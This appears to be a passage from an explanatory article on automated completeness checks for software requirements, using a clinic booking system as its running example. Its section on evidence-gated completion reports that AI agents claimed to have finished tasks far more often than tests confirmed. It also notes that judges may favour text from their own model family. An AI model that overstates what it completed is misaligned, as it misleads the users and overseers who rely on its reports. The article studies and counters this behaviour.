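All four judges, including DeepSeek's, still ranked GPT-5's complaint handling first and DeepSeek's second. GPT-5's weak bias seems not to have carried over to its successors, because the two GPT-5.6 models had the largest biases in the medical study. But the tasks and measures differ between the studies, so the change may not be entirely due to the models.

### A same-family judge that was not kind

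Another exception comes from a working system at Amazon, described in *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026). Its agents draft replies to support requests for a testing service, using only the service's documentation. To grade the drafts, a program extracted 1,121 factual claims from 192 replies, and three judges from other model families compared each claim with what the human engineer had written. A fourth judge, from the agents' own family, graded the same claims separately.

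| Grader | Correct | Incorrect | Correct as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three other families | 245 | 57 | 81% |
| Judge from the agent's family | 279 | 164 | 63% |

The same-family judge accepted more claims than the majority vote did and rejected almost three times as many. The agent would have looked considerably worse if Masoero had relied on that single judge. But a majority may be more cautious than any of its members, so some of the difference could come from voting.

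The grading also covered only claims that the agent had made, so if the agent never mentioned a time limit the customer needed to know about, there was nothing to mark. A judge that grades a related model's claims strictly can therefore still overlook everything that model left out.

### Could a bonus be a sign of a shared blind spot?

Shared blind spots are distinct from self-preference, but they can produce it. Suppose that a model leaves parents out of the clinic's specification because its idea of a booking system doesn't include them. Other judges detect the omission and take off a point, but a copy of the model misses it and takes off nothing. The copy's score is then a point higher than the others', which a study would record as self-preference.

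Some of the measured bonuses may therefore come from shared blind spots. The studies cannot show how much, because a preference for familiar wording or a particular style would produce the same numbers. The medical study's figure for bias in scores is an average over five criteria: completeness, accuracy, usefulness, and the quality and verifiability of sources. A judge that favoured its own output on completeness but not on accuracy would be much stronger evidence of a shared blind spot.

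A checker that doesn't favor models from its own family, like the one in Masoero's system, may still overlook all the same omissions as those models.

### Counting shared omissions directly

None of these studies counts how many omissions a checker misses depending on which model wrote the work. A direct test would have several models write a specification from the same description, have people who know the project list what each one lacks, and then have every model check every specification. With two models, X and Y, the results might look like this invented example:

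| Author | Omissions in its specification | Missed by X as checker | Missed by Y as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Y | 20 | 9 | 13 |

As in the study by Awuni and colleagues, misses have to be compared within each row, where the omissions stay the same and only the checker changes. In each model's own specification, that model misses four more omissions than the other does. Comparing X's 14 misses in its own specification with its 9 in Y's would mix the effect of the shared blind spot with the possibility that X leaves out things that are harder to notice.

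Existing results make it plausible that a model overlooks more of the same omissions as models from its own family than as other models, since same-model runs of a requirements task overlap heavily and judges accept their own family's text more readily. The size of this difference is much less certain, because most of the evidence concerns judgements about content that is present, and models are worse at noticing absent content. If all models find absences hard to notice, that difficulty alone will raise the correlation between models from different companies, and changing the checker may help less than the row-by-row differences on easier items suggest.

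Some omissions concern facts that no model could know. In Masoero's system, a panel of model judges found that the engineer raised a correct and important point that the agent omitted in 83.9% of the 192 cases, and that the agent raised one that the engineer omitted in 91.1%. The engineer's additions were typically about permissions, escalations and the temporary state of the system, none of which the documentation covered. Neither figure includes points that both omitted. At the clinic, two models from different companies would miss the second doctor's Thursdays just as two copies of one model would, because nobody has told either model about them.

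## What makes an automated completeness check more reliable?

Merging several models' suggestions and organizing the evidence into a graph both helped in the tests described earlier, and a checker from a different model family than the author may share fewer of its blind spots. With all three methods, a model still judges whether something is missing. Four other methods tie that judgement to something outside the model: recorded evidence, the original request, a logic solver, or an executable test.

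### Letting evidence decide when the work is finished

An agent normally decides for itself when it has finished. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable that decision is on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools to produce files. Agents built on seven models claimed completion 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the benchmark's tests confirmed it.

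For the three strongest models, this gap equals the failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 71.3% of the tasks and wrongly claimed to have finished the other 28.7%. Because it claimed completion every time, a user could not tell from the claim whether the work was complete.

Li and colleagues built SpecHarness, a program that separates an agent's request to finish from the evidence that permits it:

1. Before the agent starts, GPT-5.6 Sol reads everything the agent will see and lists the requirements, linking each one to the passage it came from.
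2. A requirement becomes mandatory only if a program can check it, and only after that program has proved itself on test cases. Vague or subjective requirements remain as advice.
3. The agent can propose an action, propose a repair or ask to finish, but it cannot edit the record of which requirements it has met.
4. The checking program inspects the resulting files and records a pass or a fail. If a file changes later, the old result no longer counts.
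5. The agent may finish only when every mandatory requirement has an up-to-date pass. Until then, it receives a report on what failed and can try again.

At the clinic, the check for line 5 might mark an appointment as missed and then look for a fee on the patient's account. If the agent had not built the fee, the account would show none, even if the agent had said that all five requirements were finished.

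| | Agent decides, average | Evidence decides, average | Agent decides, GPT-5.6 Sol | Evidence decides, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 61.1% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 85.1% |
| Listed requirements not met | 17.4% | 9.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% |
| Failed runs accepted as finished, as a share of all runs | 32.8% | 12.8% | 28.7% | 6.9% |

On average, 26.9% of runs failed, and SpecHarness still accepted nearly half of these (12.8% of all runs). Its approval is much better evidence that the work is complete than an agent's claim, but it is not proof. The agents also used 53% more tokens and 24% more time, not counting the work of listing the requirements.

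The agents in SpecHarness received feedback and further chances to repair their work, so the improvement doesn't come only from taking the final decision away from them. Li and colleagues tried to measure the effect of that change separately by removing the rule that only evidence can change the record. They report that 25.3% of all runs without the rule failed but were accepted, which is impossible because only 18.4% of those runs failed at all. The rule's contribution is therefore unknown.

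This method can catch an agent that skips a written requirement if a program can check the result. A requirement left off the list in the first step never becomes mandatory, so the method misses it. In a trial on 14 other tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol listed 77 of the 81 requirements that the researchers had marked. The method would also let the clinic's agent finish without any way for parents to book, because none of the five lines requires one.

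### Comparing the requirements with the original request

SpecHarness takes the written requirements as given, but somebody usually derived them from an earlier message, and information can get lost on the way. *REAgent* looks for this loss while its agents repair reported software problems. The process is a loop:

1. One agent reads the problem report, explores the code, and writes requirements under nine headings, such as the steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour.
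2. A second agent uses these requirements to write a repair and ten test scripts. The score is the share of scripts that the repair passes.
3. If the repair passes all ten, the program accepts it and stops.
4. Otherwise, a third agent looks for conflicts, omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. To find omissions, it compares them with the report, then names the missing information and the heading it belongs under.
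5. The first agent rewrites the requirements, and the loop continues for up to four rounds, building on the version with the best score.

The researchers ran two models on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, making 600 attempts. REAgent solved 175, and a version that fed back only the test results, without the diagnosis in step 4, solved 161. The diagnosis added 2.3 percentage points to the success rate, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from omissions.

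Exploring the code mattered more. Replacing it with a keyword search reduced the number of solved problems to 118. In one example, a report about the web framework Django didn't specify the encoding for files ending in ".Z". An ordinary agent wrongly guessed "Z", while REAgent wrote the correct value into its requirements. The code can thus supply a fact missing from the report, which a comparison with the report alone cannot do.

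The order of the steps can let an omission go undetected. Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks by email for reminders and for a message confirming each cancellation, and the first agent leaves the message out of the requirements. The second agent derives both the repair and the tests from those requirements, so neither covers the message. The repair can pass all ten tests, and the loop then stops before any agent compares the requirements with the email. Comparing the two in every round would probably improve the check with little extra computation.

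The tests are also unreliable. After four rounds, only 30.5% to 56.1% of the scripts were correct, depending on the model and benchmark, so a sound repair will often fail some of them and trigger an unnecessary search for defects. The tests were still more useful than having a model judge the requirements directly, which reduced the number of solved problems to 129.

### Translating requirements into logic

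A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once and, if they can, gives an example. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas so that a solver could look for defects.

Let *C* be background facts, such as that a flow rate is never negative, and let *ρ*₁ to *ρ*ₙ be the formulas for the requirements. The whole specification is

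*M* = *C* ∧ *ρ*₁ ∧ … ∧ *ρ*ₙ,

where ∧ means "and". The solver runs four checks:

| Check | Question for the solver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Can everything in *M* be true at once? | Yes |
| Vacuousness | Can the situation that triggers a requirement ever occur, given *C*? | Yes, for all 39 requirements with a trigger |
| Violatability | Does *C* leave any way to break the requirement? | Yes, for all 64 |
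| Redundancy | Do the other requirements already guarantee this one? | Yes, for 2 of 64 |

Leaving out a requirement can never trigger any of these four checks, so an empty specification would pass them all. A consistent set of statements stays consistent when one is removed. The second and third checks examine a single requirement together with *C*, so leaving out another requirement doesn't affect their results. Removing a requirement can only make the others less redundant.

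Acting on a redundancy flag can even cause an omission. One of the two flagged requirements is that the machine cut the filter off from the dialysis fluid when the fluid's conductivity goes outside its limits. Another requirement is that the conductivity stay within those limits, so logically the first never applies. An engineer who deleted it would remove the machine's response to a fault that can still happen. Hall and Eiers treat such flags as a reason to review the requirements, not as proof that one can be deleted.

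A separate test is better at finding missing details. Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times, and the solver compared the versions. The versions disagreed for 12 of the 64 requirements. For instance, one air-detection threshold applied from 0 to 200 mL per minute and the next from 200 to 400, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200.

The model then reworded the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. Agreement shows that the new wording is clear to this model, but the model may have picked a reading the engineers did not intend, so the program passes the result to a person. The test also fails to detect a missing detail if all five translations fill it in with the same assumption, which is a risk because runs of one model tend to share errors.

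The solver can reveal an unwritten requirement if somebody gives it a claim to test. An analyst could ask whether *M* guarantees that every patient has somebody who can book for them, and the solver might return a counterexample, such as a four-year-old who has nobody. But as with QAssist, the analyst has to think of the question. The formulas would also need a way to represent one person acting for another. Hall and Eiers fixed their list of 85 variables in advance, so a concept without a variable could not appear in any formula.

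### Running tests

A test can show that a feature is missing without anyone reading the code. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents can write such tests from a requirement without seeing the code that fulfils it. Their benchmark, Req2Test-Bench, contains 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each with the developers' own test. Each requirement describes a starting situation, an action and an expected outcome.

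To judge a test, the researchers planted small faults in the finished software, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted function call. They counted a test as adequate only if it passed on the correct software and detected every planted fault that the developers' test detected.

Eight agent configurations each wrote tests for 2,051 of the requirements. The one that passed most often, Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced a passing test for 82.8% of them but an adequate one for only 33.8%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest adequacy rate, at 35.9%. A test is adequate only if it detects every fault. If detecting 95% of the faults is enough, Codex's adequacy rate rises to 53.9%, still far below its pass rate.

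Most of the inadequate tests ran the faulty code without detecting the fault. Among the inadequate Codex tests, 77.9% executed a planted fault that the developers' test caught, yet still passed. A test for the clinic's fifth requirement could be inadequate in the same way if it marked an appointment as missed and confirmed that the calendar showed this, but didn't check for the fee that the work had also left out.

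Qi and colleagues examined 200 inadequate tests from five configurations to find out why they were inadequate. In each configuration, 90% to 99% of the tests fell short where the requirement didn't state the starting situation or the expected outcome. In 120 of the 200 cases, the missing information was in project files that the agent could read. In most of the others, it was only in the developers' hidden tests.

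Using a more expensive model helped little. With Codex, GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much per test as GPT-6 Luna and produced an adequate test 3 percentage points more often. Making the requirements more explicit helped much more. On 17 requirements that left part of the outcome unstated, one researcher spelled out what the developers' test checked, and the number of adequate tests from Luna rose from 2 to 14. On 60 requirements with an unclear starting situation, it rose from 25 to 36. The researcher already knew what the developers' tests checked, so these results show how much the missing details help but not how easily a team could find them.

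Telling the model to use the project's own test data and helper code is more practical. This raised the share of adequate tests by 6 to 15 percentage points for three configurations on 231 requirements.

Tests can catch a missing feature if the requirement states it and the test checks the right outcome, but they cannot catch the parents missing from the clinic's requirements, because there is no scenario to turn into a test.

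### What does a reviewer need from a list of flags?

The unwritten requirements, and the flags on the written ones, still need a person's judgement. On the NASA requirements, only about one in three of Claude Opus 4.7's completeness flags agreed with the experts. If a reviewer takes *t* minutes to check a flag and the precision is *p*, each real gap costs

*t* / *p* minutes.

If each flag takes five minutes to check, finding a real gap takes 15 minutes at a precision of one in three. It takes nearly three hours with the detector described earlier that raised 34 flags per gap. If better evidence cut the time per flag to one minute, these times would fall to 3 minutes and 34 minutes. Halving the time per flag saves as much time as doubling the precision, and may be easier.

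Reviewers may not benefit from a model's help. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 computer engineering students looked for defects in the requirements of two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. They identified defects less accurately with ChatGPT and did not save a significant amount of time. Students generally improved in the second session, but those who had started with ChatGPT improved less.

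The experiment is only indirect evidence about omissions, because its nine types of defect, such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers, did not include missing requirements. The students were novices, and they chatted with older models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) instead of reading a prepared list. Experienced analysts might do better, but the result is a good reason to measure the reviewer and the model together.

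A flag that a reviewer could check quickly might look like this:

| Part of the flag | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|
| What is missing | No line lets one person book for another. |
| Reason to expect it | The old appointment book lists patients aged four. |
| Closest existing text | Line 1 lets "a registered patient" book. |
| Case that goes wrong | A four-year-old needs an appointment and has no phone. |
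| Question to settle it | Who may book and cancel for a child, and up to what age? |

The reason for a flag matters, since a model can flag something only because similar systems have it, as with the star ratings for doctors. A reviewer can dismiss such a flag faster if general knowledge is listed as its only source. If the flag doesn't include the closest existing text, the reviewer has to search the whole specification to confirm that something is absent.

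Some evidence suggests that links to sources and concrete cases help, though none of it comes from human readers. Li and colleagues called a failure report actionable if it identified the requirement, the failed condition and what to repair. SpecHarness produced actionable reports 96.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for agents working without its record. Hall and Eiers had a model answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do and correct its rejected answers. The model ended with 80.0% correct when the feedback named the requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when it was also given a concrete case. The same solver supplied the cases and marked the answers, and a person may not need as much help.

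A list should also include the items the checker examined and found present, with the evidence for each. Otherwise, the reviewer can't tell whether it checked cancellations and found nothing wrong or never checked them. Flags with serious consequences should come first, even if only one model raised them.

One reviewer may not be enough. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) concludes that neither a model nor a single person is reliable at labelling defects in wording, because so much depends on context. For omissions, a second reviewer with a different job is probably more useful than a second programmer. The clinic could ask its receptionist to write down what she thinks is missing before she sees the model's list. She might note, for example, that the second doctor works only on Thursdays. Nobody seems to have tested this precaution on omissions, but it takes little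 effort.
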